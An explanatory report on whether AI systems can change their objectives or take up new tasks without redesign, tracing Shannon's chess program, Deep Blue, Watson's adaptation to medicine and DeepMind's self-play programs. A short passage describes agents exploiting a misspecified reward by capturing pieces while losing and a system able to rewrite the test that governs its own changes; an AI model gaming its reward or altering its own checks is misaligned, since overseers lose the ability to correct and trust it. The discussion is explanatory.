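# Can AI systems change their own objectives or learn new tasks without redesign?

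## What counts as an objective, a new task and a redesign

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often divide systems into narrow and general ones. A narrow system performs well only on the task or domain its makers built or trained it for, such as chess or driving. A general system can take up many different tasks, including ones its makers did not prepare it for. Systems can also fall between the two. LessWrong's *Narrow AI*, an entry in the reference pages of an online forum about reasoning and AI, places large language models, the programs behind chatbots, well towards the general end because the domain of text is so large. One way to place a system on this scale is to ask what it would take to give it a different job.

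Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, proposed a test of this kind in 2013 while answering readers' questions on LessWrong. He had suggested that boards of experts review AI research and separate projects confined to one domain from those that might lead to general intelligence, and a reader asked where he saw the line. Yampolskiy replied that a system is domain-specific if nobody can switch it to a different domain without redesigning it. He said he could not use Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to sort mail, or Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to drive cars. Deep Blue would not learn to sort mail however many times he demonstrated the process. An average person can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter. Someone may have to spend time teaching the skill, but people learn efficiently, perhaps just by watching. An artificial general intelligence,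 of which Yampolskiy said he had no examples, would also be able to switch domains.

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky make a similar distinction in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that Deep Blue cannot even play checkers, and they compare such programs to animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a beaver cannot learn to build a hive. A human can learn to do both by watching.

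Both versions emphasize learning. But a move from chess to mail involves a change of aim as well as skill, and either can change without the other. A chess professional who takes a job in a sorting office learns a new task, but she may sort letters for the same reason she played chess, to earn a living. A clerk in the same office who stops caring about the post and starts to misroute letters on purpose has a new goal but has learned nothing. Yampolskiy's criterion therefore covers both whether a system can learn a new task and whether it can change its ultimate goal, and evidence that it can do one is not evidence that it can do the other.

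### Goals inside a chess program

In this report, a *task* is a particular problem with its own inputs, permitted actions and standard of success. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) outlined a program for one such task. Shannon chose chess partly because its permitted moves and ultimate goal, checkmate, are sharply defined. The program's input is the position, stored mainly as 64 numbers, one per square. Its actions are the legal moves, and its standard of success is the result of the game.

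In principle a computer could follow every line of play to the end. Shannon put the number of lines at about 10^120, so that a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. His program therefore looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula:

score = Σ vᵢ(nᵢ − nᵢ′)

The sum runs over the features of a position. For each feature i, nᵢ is White's count, nᵢ′ is Black's count, and vᵢ is the value Shannon gave it. A queen is worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. A doubled, backward or isolated pawn loses its owner half a point, and each legal move open to a player adds a tenth of a point. To account for checkmate, the king is worth 200, more than all the other terms can add up to. When the program plays White, it assumes that Black will always choose the reply that gives the lowest score, and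 it picks the move whose worst outcome has the highest score. In an example with three candidate moves, Black's best replies leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the move that leads to +1.

An *objective* is whatever a system's choices are scored against, such as a win, a reward or a correct answer. A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and a *subgoal* is one it adopts only because it serves another goal. In the chess program, winning is the final goal and gaining material is a subgoal. Playing a particular opening is also a subgoal. Shannon suggested storing a few hundred standard openings, which the machine would follow until the opponent deviated or the stored line ran out. When two goals conflict, the lower-ranking one gives way. The program will sacrifice a queen for a checkmate within the range of its calculations, and the formula never makes it worthwhile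 to give up such a checkmate for material.

Subgoals are also easy to alter. The same chess program plays more cautiously and positionally if it penalizes positional weaknesses more heavily, and more tactically if it searches forced lines more intensively. Its style of play changes a good deal, but its objective is still checkmate.

The program chooses each move using the formula's output, which only estimates who is winning. When a material lead is misleading, the program still plays for material. A written objective can therefore differ from the goal it stands in for, even in a program this simple.

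For now, calling a chess program's goal "final", or pursued for its own sake, can simply mean that the goal is at the top of the ordering, with no claim about desires or experience. Some stand-in for winning figures in the program's computations and steers its choices. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example of a toaster is a useful contrast, because its purpose exists in the designer's mind and not in the toaster's workings.

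An objective is also different from the use that people have in mind for a system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), written to explain the European Union's AI Act, treat objectives as internal to the system and the "intended purpose", which is the use the provider means the system to have, as external. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, and the intended purpose of helping one department with its work. By the same reasoning, Shannon's program would have the same objective whether a school used it as a tutor or a museum put it on show. The guidelines also separate explicit objectives, which a developer encodes directly, from implicit ones, which an observer has to infer from the system's behaviour and which may arise from its training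 data. A change in an implicit objective is much harder to establish, since nobody has a written original to compare it with.

### Weights, training, rewards and policies

Shannon chose the numbers in his formula by hand, but most current systems get theirs by training. A model's *weights* are its adjustable numbers, and a large model has billions of them. *Training* adjusts the weights, usually in many small steps, so that the model's outputs score better against some objective.

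One of the European Commission's examples is a spam filter. People label a collection of emails as spam or not spam, and the filter's objective is to match those labels. It learns from these examples how to map an email's features to a label, then applies that mapping to new emails.

Other systems learn by trial and error, which researchers call reinforcement learning. A robot arm that learns to grasp objects is a typical case. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to how well the agent is doing, and the *policy* is the mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. In chess, the natural reward function gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or for any position before the end. Training changes the policy, so that moves which tended to lead to losses become less likely, but it doesn't change the reward function. Researchers count the reward function as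 part of the agent's surroundings, no matter how close to the agent it is computed, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. In this standard setting, a program can therefore go from random moves to mastery without any change in its objective.

A designer might reward a game-playing agent for capturing pieces as well as for winning, hoping to speed up learning. The agent may then find ways to capture pieces while losing the game, because the designer has made a subgoal part of the objective. Training may also produce a policy that pursues something that merely correlated with high reward during training, which is harder to detect. Establishing what a trained system pursues therefore requires evidence beyond the reward function used to train it.

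### Five places to make a change

Suppose somebody wants a game-playing system to sort letters. There are five places to make the change, and they differ in who makes it and in what governs it while staying fixed.

The most direct place to make a change is the code or the hardware. Engineers write routines that read addresses instead of chess positions, attach a machine that moves letters, and replace the scoring formula. Nothing in the old program limits what they can change, and only their own purposes stay fixed. Shannon's design would normally be changed this way. He wrote in Scientific American in February 1950 that the machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn by its mistakes, although a designer could easily weaken its play by changing the program.

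To change a system's weights, people choose new data or a new reward function, and a training procedure adjusts the weights. The code, the structure of the network and the training rule stay the same, and the objective stays fixed during the training run. Shannon sketched an early version, though he doubted that the methods then available were practical. A higher-level program would vary the coefficients in the formula and keep the values that won the largest share of games. The program could change the value of a bishop without human intervention, but not the criterion for choosing that value, which was the share of games won.

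The third place is the input. A user types an instruction, or shows the model a few examples of letters and the bins they belong in, and the model takes up the task. This is in-context learning. Whoever controls the input makes the change, and the weights stay fixed, along with whatever tendency training gave the model to follow or refuse instructions. The European Commission's account of "adaptiveness" helps distinguish this from retraining. Under that account, an adapted system may give different results from the earlier system for the same inputs. A model that has only read a new instruction would not pass this test, because restoring the old input brings back the old behaviour.

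An autotelic agent generates its own goals and practises them. In a mail room, it might try stacking envelopes and then grouping them by size before anyone had asked it to sort anything. But its designers supplied the rule it uses to invent goals and choose among them, such as a preference for goals on which it is making progress, and that rule stays fixed as the agent's tasks change.

Last, a system may rewrite its own code or direct the retraining of its own weights. The test that decides which rewrites to keep usually stays fixed, as do any hardware and permissions beyond the system's control. If the system can rewrite the test too, it can in principle change anything inside itself, and whether its final goal survives depends on which changes it chooses to make.

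These places can combine, as when a company trains a model to follow instructions and a customer then supplies one. For each change, it therefore helps to ask whether a higher-level objective changed too. A chatbot that writes a poem and then debugs a program has switched tasks by any ordinary standard, but if it did both because training had shaped it to carry out requests, the case for saying that its final goal changed is weak.

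### Strict and loose readings of "redesign"

Yampolskiy's criterion depends on the meaning of "redesign", which he did not define. New circuits and new code clearly count, but it is hard to say whether retraining does.

The spam filter's owners could replace the labels "spam" and "not spam" with "urgent" and "can wait", run the same training program on the relabelled emails, and get a filter that does a different job, all without changing any code. On a strict reading, they have still redesigned the filter, because people changed its weights, the numbers that determine everything it does. On a loose reading, the same program has learned something new from new data, as it was designed to do. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "system". Retraining replaces the system if the word means the trained filter, including its weights, but is part of the system's normal operation if it means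 the network plus its training procedure.

Many classifications depend on whether a training run counts as redesign. If so, any system that needs one to change tasks is domain-specific, and only a system that can switch through its input or on its own is not. Otherwise, the criterion covers mainly hand-built programs that have no way of learning another task, and it excludes learning programs that most people would call narrow, such as the spam filter.

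Watson shows how easily judgments about a system can change. In a timeline of AI milestones, Yampolskiy (2016) wrote that Watson was then training to give medical advice to doctors and that it "is capable of mastering any domain of knowledge". Three years earlier, he had used Watson as an example of domain-specific AI. The two remarks do not strictly contradict each other, because driving a car is not a domain of knowledge in the way that medicine is, and a machine could master every such domain and still be unable to drive. But Watson's move from quiz questions to medicine counts as a switch without redesign only if training is not redesign.

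His comparison with people also favours the loose reading. He allowed that a person may need teaching before starting work as a cook, and did not count the teaching as redesign, although it presumably changes the brain. Anyone who treats retraining a network differently needs a reason, and a fairly good one is the amount of work other people have to do. The spam filter needs an engineer to collect thousands of labelled examples, choose an objective and decide when to stop, while someone learning to cook by watching does not. On this view the strict and loose readings are the ends of a scale, and a system's place on it depends on how much of the switch it manages for itself.

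Lawmakers have had to draw lines for practical reasons, and their lines follow neither reading. Under *Recital 128* of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system counts as new, and needs a fresh assessment, if its intended purpose changes or if a change such as a different software architecture may affect its compliance. Learning that continues after the sale does not make the system new if the supplier planned for the changes and had them assessed beforehand. A system that took up an entirely different job without being altered, as Yampolskiy asked of a general intelligence, could therefore be a new system in law.

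For general-purpose models, EU rules use the amount of computation to decide when a modified model counts as new. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies or fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data) takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. A law firm's summary of the rules, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), adds that the threshold applies only to outsiders, so further training by the original developer never produces a new model. The rules are meant to assign regulatory duties rather than to define generality. Oddly, if the original developer and another company ran the same large retraining job on the same weights, only the other company would end up with a new model.

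## How Deep Blue and Watson had their goals built in

IBM built both of Yampolskiy's examples of domain-specific AI, and its engineers published enough detail to show how each machine's objective was built in and what changing it would have required. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. Watson beat two of the best human *Jeopardy!* players in 2011. Deep Blue's designers put most of its chess functions into custom chips, whose circuits nobody could alter after manufacture, while Watson's designers used software components that they could add, remove and retrain. This made Watson much easier to adapt to new tasks, although people still had to do most of that work.

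### From a chess position to a move

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 30 general-purpose processors, each with 16 chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. One processor, the master, searched the first few moves from the current position. It passed the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched a few moves further and passed their own results to the chips. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, explains how the machine divided a search 12 plies deep, where a ply is one move by one player. The master covered the first four plies, all 30 processors the next four, and the chips the last four. Every four plies multiply the number of positions by about a thousand, so the chips examined over 99% of the positions, even though software controlled about two thirds of the depth. In its longer searches during the 1997 match, the machine averaged 126 million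 positions a second.

To choose among moves, Deep Blue used the rule that Shannon had proposed, which is known as minimax. If V(p) is the value of a position p to the computer, then:

- V(p) = the evaluation of p, if the search stops there;
- V(p) = the highest V among the positions one move later, if it is the computer's turn;
- V(p) = the lowest V among the positions one move later, if it is the opponent's turn.

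As in Shannon's program, the evaluation estimates how far ahead the computer is, roughly in units of a pawn. Suppose Deep Blue has two possible moves and the opponent has two replies to each:

| Deep Blue's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a knight takes a pawn | +1 (opponent leaves the knight alone) | −2 (opponent takes the knight) | −2 |
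| B: a quiet move | +0.5 | +2 | +0.5 |

Move A might win a pawn, but the rule assumes that the opponent will take the knight, so Deep Blue plays B. If the machine examines B first, it can abandon A as soon as it finds the reply that takes the knight, because A is already worse than B whatever the other reply leads to. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves a great deal of work when the search examines good moves first.

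Each chip generated moves, evaluated positions and controlled its own small search. The move generator was an 8 by 8 array of logic circuits, laid out like a chessboard. It computed all possible moves at once and produced captures first, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones. The evaluation had a fast part, which added up the values of the pieces, adjusted for their positions, and a slow part, which scanned the board column by column for features such as pins, trapped pieces and king safety.

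A chip could recognize about 8,000 patterns, and each pattern had a number. For a rook, the number depended on whether pawns of either colour stood on its file (its column of the board), whether anything blocked its path, and how close the file was to the centre. The rook earned extra points if the file was next to the enemy king.

These numbers, the weights of the evaluation, were easy to change. A program on the master processor set them at the start of every search to suit the position. The chips scaled some of them further as pieces left the board, so that king safety counted for little in an endgame. The weights therefore changed automatically from move to move, but by rules that the designers had written. Hsu reports that the designers also changed weights between games of the 1997 match. They set most of the values by hand, but for the weights on pawns sheltering the king, they used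 an automatic method that learned from examples, and found that their own values had been too low.

Nobody could add a pattern to a finished chip. To make Deep Blue recognise a new one, the team had to approximate it with patterns already there or make another chip. The hardware of an earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, could not detect when the two sides' bishops stood on squares of opposite colours, which makes a draw much more likely. The team tried to fix this with a software patch, but it slowed the machine and caused errors where software and hardware met. The Deep Blue chip had a connection for an external programmable circuit that could have supplied extra evaluation terms, but the team ran out of time to use it.

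Kasparov and an earlier Deep Blue were level after four games of their 1996 match. He then worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. IBM designed a new chip, which raised the number of patterns from about 6,400 to over 8,000, partly to fix problems those games had exposed. Kasparov had adapted within about a week, but Deep Blue's designers took until the rematch 15 months later to adapt the machine.

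Deep Blue's objective was spread across several components. The score for checkmate defined a win, the minimax rule determined which side's win counted, and thousands of weights served as a substitute for winning when checkmate was too far ahead for the search to reach. Hsu remarks that chess computers optimize exactly what their programmers tell them to, which sometimes leads to moves no human would play. His remedy was to give the chip more chess knowledge, including knowledge that chess books leave unstated.

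Deep Blue's closest thing to an adjustable goal was what Campbell and colleagues call the "contempt" table. It raised or lowered the score of a draw so that the machine would seek draws or avoid them, depending on the opponent and the state of the match. A player who needs half a point to win a match has a slightly different aim from one who needs a full point. But the table only changed the value of a draw on a scale that Deep Blue's designers had provided, and the goal was still to win the match.

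### Checkers, and chess played to lose

Nobody seems to have tried to make IBM's Deep Blue play checkers, or play chess with the aim of getting itself checkmated, but its design makes it fairly clear what would have carried over to those tasks.

| Part of Deep Blue | Checkers | Chess played to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, and software that shares out the work | Survive | Survive |
| Minimax rule | Survives | Survives |
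| Rules for searching some lines more deeply | General ones survive; those about checks and pawns do not | Survive, but need retuning |
| Move generator | Useless | Survives, though it puts moves in a poor order |
| The 8,000 patterns | Useless | Survive |
| The weights on the patterns | Useless | Need new values |
| Opening book | Useless | Useless |
| Endgame databases | Useless | Need recomputing |

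Checkers also uses an 8 by 8 board, but the pieces move diagonally and capture by jumping, sometimes several times in a turn, and the chip's wiring can't handle those moves. Engineers would have had to write a new move generator and a new evaluation in software and run them on the 30 processors, leaving all 480 chips idle. The new program might have played well, since checkers is a simpler game, but it would have kept little of Deep Blue except a general method of searching game trees, most of which chess programmers already knew.

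The work needed to make Deep Blue play to lose would depend on the opponent. Against someone who still wants to win, the engineers could have the master play the move with the lowest value instead of the highest. In the example above, the machine would choose A and offer its knight, and a player of Kasparov's strength would go on to win. The engineers would also have to turn off pruning at the first move, because pruning establishes that a move is bad without measuring how bad.

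The problem is harder if the opponent is also trying to lose, because the engineers would have to reverse the scores themselves. Move A now leads to −1 or +2, and move B to −0.5 or −2. The machine must value each move by the reply that is worst for it, so A is worth −1 and B is worth −2. It chooses A again, but this time the predicted reply leaves the knight alone.

Reversing every weight would still produce a weak player, because it would give its pieces away, and a player usually needs plenty of pieces to force an unwilling opponent to checkmate it. People would have to work out what a promising position looks like in this new game, and some of the relevant patterns might not be on the chip.

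Reversing Deep Blue's ultimate aim, so that it tries to lose, would therefore take less engineering than switching it to checkers, at least if it doesn't have to play well afterwards. Switching to checkers would keep the aim of winning but make most of the machine useless. People would have to make all the changes in either case, because Deep Blue had no procedure for rewiring its move generator or for changing its aim from winning to losing.

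### From a clue to the buzzer

In *Jeopardy!*, a host reads out a clue and the first contestant to press a buzzer may respond. A correct response earns the clue's dollar value and a wrong one loses the same amount. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes DeepQA, the software behind IBM's contestant, Watson. It combined more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding possible answers and weighing evidence.

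One example is the clue "In 1594 he took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia." Watson first parses the sentence and looks for a word that indicates what kind of thing the answer is, in this case "he". It then searches its stored encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, with no connection to the web, and extracts several hundred candidate answers. A quick filter cuts these to about 100. If the correct answer is not among the candidates, later steps cannot recover it.

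Watson next gathers more evidence for each surviving candidate, often by searching again with the candidate's name added to the query. More than 50 programs then score the evidence using factors such as the grammar of a passage, the reliability of its source, places and dates. For the clue about Andalusia, the two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. A program that compares dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes, who lived from 1547 to 1616.

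Finally, Watson merges candidates that mean the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and a statistical model combines each answer's scores into one confidence figure. The model learned how much weight to give each scoring program when IBM trained it on questions with known answers.

Watson then has to decide whether to buzz. Leaving aside rivals and the state of the game, a contestant with probability p of being right about a clue worth v dollars can expect to gain

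pv − (1 − p)v = (2p − 1)v

from answering. This is positive when p is above one half. On an $800 clue, 70% confidence is worth $320 on average, and 40% confidence is worth −$160. Watson's actual decision also took the state of the game into account, as a sensible human's would. A contestant who is far behind with few clues left may do well to gamble.

Watson therefore had two objectives. Its ranking model was trained to match an answer key. Its buzzing and betting strategy aimed to win the match, an objective IBM's team built in through statistical models of players and games, with some reinforcement learning. Answering correctly was a subgoal of winning, so the strategy could keep Watson silent when it had a probable but risky answer. Because the two objectives were separate, IBM could later remove the game strategy and keep the question answering.

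Watson's subject matter was very broad, but its task was much narrower than that suggests. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 distinct words for the type of answer wanted, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. IBM and the show's producers, however, agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound and categories in which the host has to explain what to do. In one of these categories, "Decode the Postal Codes", the host tells contestants that each word consists of two state abbreviations and asks for the states, so "Vain" yields Virginia and Indiana. A human contestant can learn this task from a sentence of instruction. Without such categories, the contest did not test whether Watson could do the same. Watson did handle some recurring puzzles, such as pairs of rhyming answers, but its programmers had prepared it for those.

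### Moving Watson to another set of questions

IBM began the Watson project by trying to adapt older question-answering systems to *Jeopardy!*, and they performed poorly. A four-person team at IBM had spent six years on one called PIQUANT, which answered about a third of the questions correctly on a standard test run by the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). After four weeks of adaptation, it got 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues right. OpenEphyra, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, scored 45% on one set of TREC questions but, with very little adaptation, under 15% on *Jeopardy!*. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning would have helped both systems.

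The team later tested adapting DeepQA in the other direction, from *Jeopardy!* to TREC, whose questions have a much simpler form. They measured its accuracy on TREC questions before and after adaptation, in 2008 and again in 2010.

| Year | Before | After | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | about 35% | over 60% | Components from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra that identify answer types and find candidates; a ranking model trained on TREC questions |
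| 2010 | 51% | 67% | A similar adaptation, with an extra step that drew on a ranking model trained on *Jeopardy!* questions |

The adapted system beat both older systems on the test those systems were designed for. DeepQA's score without adaptation also rose, from about 35% to 51%, after two years of work aimed mainly at *Jeopardy!*. This is good evidence that its methods were useful beyond the quiz show. However, much of the improvement came from researchers writing better components, so the rise is little evidence of what the system could learn for itself.

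Integrating the borrowed parts in 2008 took just a few weeks, but those parts were the product of years of other people's work on TREC, and the move would presumably have taken longer without them. The experiment's published scores also don't separate the effect of the new components, which are a redesign by any definition, from the effect of retraining the ranking model, which is the disputed case. The two tasks were also closely related, since both start with a question in English and end with a short answer that a judge can mark right or wrong.

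### Watson goes to medical school

Moving Watson to medicine was a bigger change. Slides on the project hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, divide the adaptation into content, training and functional changes. For content, the team loaded medical textbooks, journals and guidelines. For training, they supplied sample questions with correct answers so that Watson could learn new weights for its components. For the functional changes, they wrote new programs to analyse questions, generate candidate answers and judge evidence in medicine.

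The roughly 5,000 training questions came from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz for medical trainees that the American College of Physicians runs. A typical question is which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease (the answer is APC). The format is close to that of *Jeopardy!*, which made the quiz a convenient first step.

IBM's team then tested Watson on 188 questions it had not seen and published the results as "Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!". William Hersh, a researcher in medical information retrieval, summarized them in a blog post, Informatics Professor's *What is a Thinking Informatician to Think of IBM's Watson?* (2013). The test measured how often the right answer appeared among Watson's top ten, which was 49% of the time for the baseline system and 77% for the fully adapted one. Hersh was glad to see a proper evaluation but found it limited. The paper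 did not compare Watson with any other search system, and when he typed its three sample questions into Google, the top result contained the answer each time. The paper also left out the 188 test questions, and no doctor had used the system on a real case.

A top-ten list may be just what a doctor wants when considering possible diagnoses, though it would be no use to a quiz contestant, who gets one response. Watson no longer had to decide whether to buzz, and there was no prize money, but its underlying objective was still to rank correct answers highly, now with a different answer key. The people running the project changed its purpose without any involvement from Watson.

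Some parts of the old software carried over more easily than others. Kohn's *Putting IBM Watson to Work In Healthcare* (2012), a set of slides from IBM's research division, gives three examples. Programs that reason about dates could also help with the order and timing of symptoms. Programs that reason about geography could be reworked for the human body, to follow a pain from the fingertips up the arm. Matching medical terms to the words patients use needed new algorithms. The quiz show had also imposed limits. Kohn's *Clinical Decision Support* (2012) lists constraints on the original Watson including a three-second response time, a fixed body of content and a single questioner at a time.

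*AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012), IBM's manual for moving Watson to a new field, describes a repeating cycle. Engineers build and train the system, experts in the new field check its answers and evidence, and researchers sort the errors into classes. The researchers then estimate how much accuracy would rise if they eliminated each class, invent algorithms for the most promising ones, and start again. Inventing the algorithms is the most expensive part. Ferrucci and Brown state that a new domain requires new technologies, so by its makers' own account, Watson could not take on a new domain without redesign.

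Even within medicine, Watson needed new software to handle a different kind of question. Licensing exams often describe a patient in a paragraph and ask for a diagnosis or treatment, and no single document contains the answer. Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) built WatsonPaths, a system that breaks the description into separate findings, asks Watson about each one, and links the answers in a graph. If a patient has a tremor at rest, one link may lead from the tremor to Parkinson's disease and another from Parkinson's to the affected part of the brain. The system then calculates which final answer has the best support.

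On 500 unseen multiple-choice questions, for which guessing would score about 20%, a simple text search got 30.6% right. Watson, already adapted to medicine, got 42.0%, and WatsonPaths got 48.0%. On the 156 questions that asked directly for a diagnosis, the three systems scored 41.0%, 53.8% and 64.1%, respectively. Watson transferred to these questions to some extent, beating the search by 11 points on the full set. But someone had to build WatsonPaths as a second system to try combining the facts, which a person who could answer the quiz questions could try without that help.

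Watson for Oncology, the best-known medical product of this work, also depended on people to supply its standard of success. Anybody can look up the answer to a trivia question, but good doctors may disagree about the best treatment for a particular cancer. Oncologists at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson on treatments for lung cancer, according to CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal. A system trained this way has its trainers' judgment as its objective, so a hospital with different views would have to retrain it.

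IBM eventually sold its Watson Health business, as Current Analysis' *IBM Sells Watson Health* (2022) recounts. The sale is weak evidence that the technology couldn't learn, since a product can fail for many other reasons.

### Narrowness, understanding and IBM's case

Kasparov's defeat prompted many commentators to argue that Deep Blue was not really intelligent. The computer scientist Drew McDermott agreed but rejected the usual argument. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) says that Deep Blue is unintelligent "because it is so narrow". It could win a game but could not recognize a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. McDermott considered breadth, the ability to respond creatively to many kinds of situation, the essence of intelligence.

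The commentators argued that Deep Blue merely searched blindly through millions of moves, without understanding any of them. McDermott replied that any successful explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as a single neuron is not intelligent. Suppose a grandmaster's skill consists largely of comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions. We call this insight because the grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, but a computer that made the same comparisons one by one would look as blind as Deep Blue. Grandmasters can't settle the matter by reporting that they don't search that way, since people are unaware of most of what their brains do. McDermott called Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent, with a great deal of knowledge about a tiny area.

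His objection, like Yampolskiy's later one, is to what the machine could not do. If the problem is narrowness, a machine that computes in the same blind way but handles many more situations would be more intelligent.

The philosopher John Searle wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2011 that Watson did not know it had won. Warthen quotes the article at length in *Just FYI*. Searle based his claim on his well-known thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back symbols that make excellent answers. He seems fluent to them but understands nothing. Searle argued that a computer, like the man, has only symbols and rules for manipulating them. Since symbols are not meanings, he concluded, no computer understands anything merely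 by running a program, so Watson did not understand the questions, its answers or its victory.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he does not. McDermott's point about neurons suggests something similar. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. Philosophers remain divided over this.

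Whoever is right, Searle's argument is about understanding and doesn't affect how many tasks a machine can take up. Searle stipulates that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Such a room could discuss chess, medicine and mail sorting, and learn the rules of a new game from a description. It would be general by Yampolskiy's test but, if Searle is right, would understand nothing. Conversely, a creature might understand chess and be unable to learn anything else. Searle's argument does affect what it means to say that Watson had the goal of winning. If he is right, Watson did not care about winning or know what winning was. Even so, its strategy scored its choices by their effect on the match, and engineers could replace that objective with another.

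David Ferrucci, who led IBM's Watson team, told MD News that the team had expected to make the technology general enough to apply elsewhere. The TREC results and the medical quiz support him, because engineers adapted DeepQA to new questions with large gains in accuracy and kept much of its software. Nobody could have done the same with Deep Blue's chips. But an extensible architecture only makes redesign easier, and a system must do without redesign to pass Yampolskiy's test.

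Ferrucci and Brown expected that as the stock of algorithms grew, adapting Watson to each new field would continue to need less research, until it consisted mostly of loading content and training the system. Lally and colleagues similarly designed WatsonPaths to work across domains and thought it would suit problems such as car repair. However, they tested it only in medicine, where it relied on a medical dictionary and on medical students to label its training data. At every stage of Watson's development, people chose the next task, decided what would count as success and wrote the missing parts, while training supplied the weights.

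## Game programs that learn by playing

Shannon only sketched a program that could tune its own scoring formula, and Deep Blue's designers set most of the numbers in theirs by hand. Between 2015 and 2019, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built a series of programs that learned to judge positions from the results of games, most of which they played against themselves, a method called self-play. By the end of the series, one learning algorithm could reach superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and could also play dozens of video games, but it had to train a new player from scratch for each game.

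### From human games to self-play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board and try to surround territory. A game can last 350 moves, and *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) explains that the tree of possible moves is far too large for the methods that had worked in chess.

DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, replaced the written formula with two neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on many adjustable weights. A policy network proposed promising moves, and a value network estimated who would win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how DeepMind trained them in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves from a collection that Sublime puts at 30 million moves from 160,000 games. It then improved by trial and error, and the value network learned to predict the winners of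 games the policy network played against itself. People also chose features of the position for the networks to use. This program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1 in March 2016.

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It had a single network that started with random weights and took only the stones on the board as input. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. This network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but had started from human games and human-chosen features.

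The team also trained a network of the same design only to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Training scored the first network on agreement with experts and AlphaGo Zero on winning, and past a certain point these objectives lead to different moves.

### One training cycle

AlphaZero, also from 2017, extended the method to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a training cycle nearly the same as AlphaGo Zero's.

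The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The first, **p**, is a list of probabilities for the possible moves. The second, v, is an estimate of the result for the player whose turn it is, where +1 is a win and −1 a loss. For example, if there are three legal moves, the network might give them probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and output a v of 0.2, a slight advantage for that player.

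The program then searches ahead using a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that samples lines of play instead of examining them all. It simulates 800 lines, and at each step along a line it picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the lines that have already gone through that move. U is a bonus that rises with the network's probability for the move and shrinks each time the program tries it. When a line reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the averages. The search therefore begins with moves the network rates as likely and shifts towards those with the best average evaluations.

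Suppose 560 of the 800 lines begin with the first move, 160 with the second and 80 with the third. Dividing by 800 gives the search probabilities **π**, which are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The program picks a move at random according to these probabilities, then does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, on the same scale as v, with 0 for a draw. Suppose the player in the example loses, so z = −1.

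Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce a quantity known as the loss:

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² is the squared error in the predicted result. In the example it is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. A single game is weak evidence, since the player may have lost through a later blunder, but over millions of games this term pushes v towards the average result from similar positions.
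- −**π**ᵀ log **p** measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. For each move, it multiplies the search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability, then adds these products and reverses the sign. In the example it comes to about 1.15. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.80 if the network had given 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to begin with.
- c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant c. It penalizes large weights, which helps to stop the network from fitting accidents of the training games.

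The program then plays more games with the adjusted network. The cycle works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to copy those moves, which makes the next search stronger. Silver and colleagues rated the final AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 with its network alone. On this scale, a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning.

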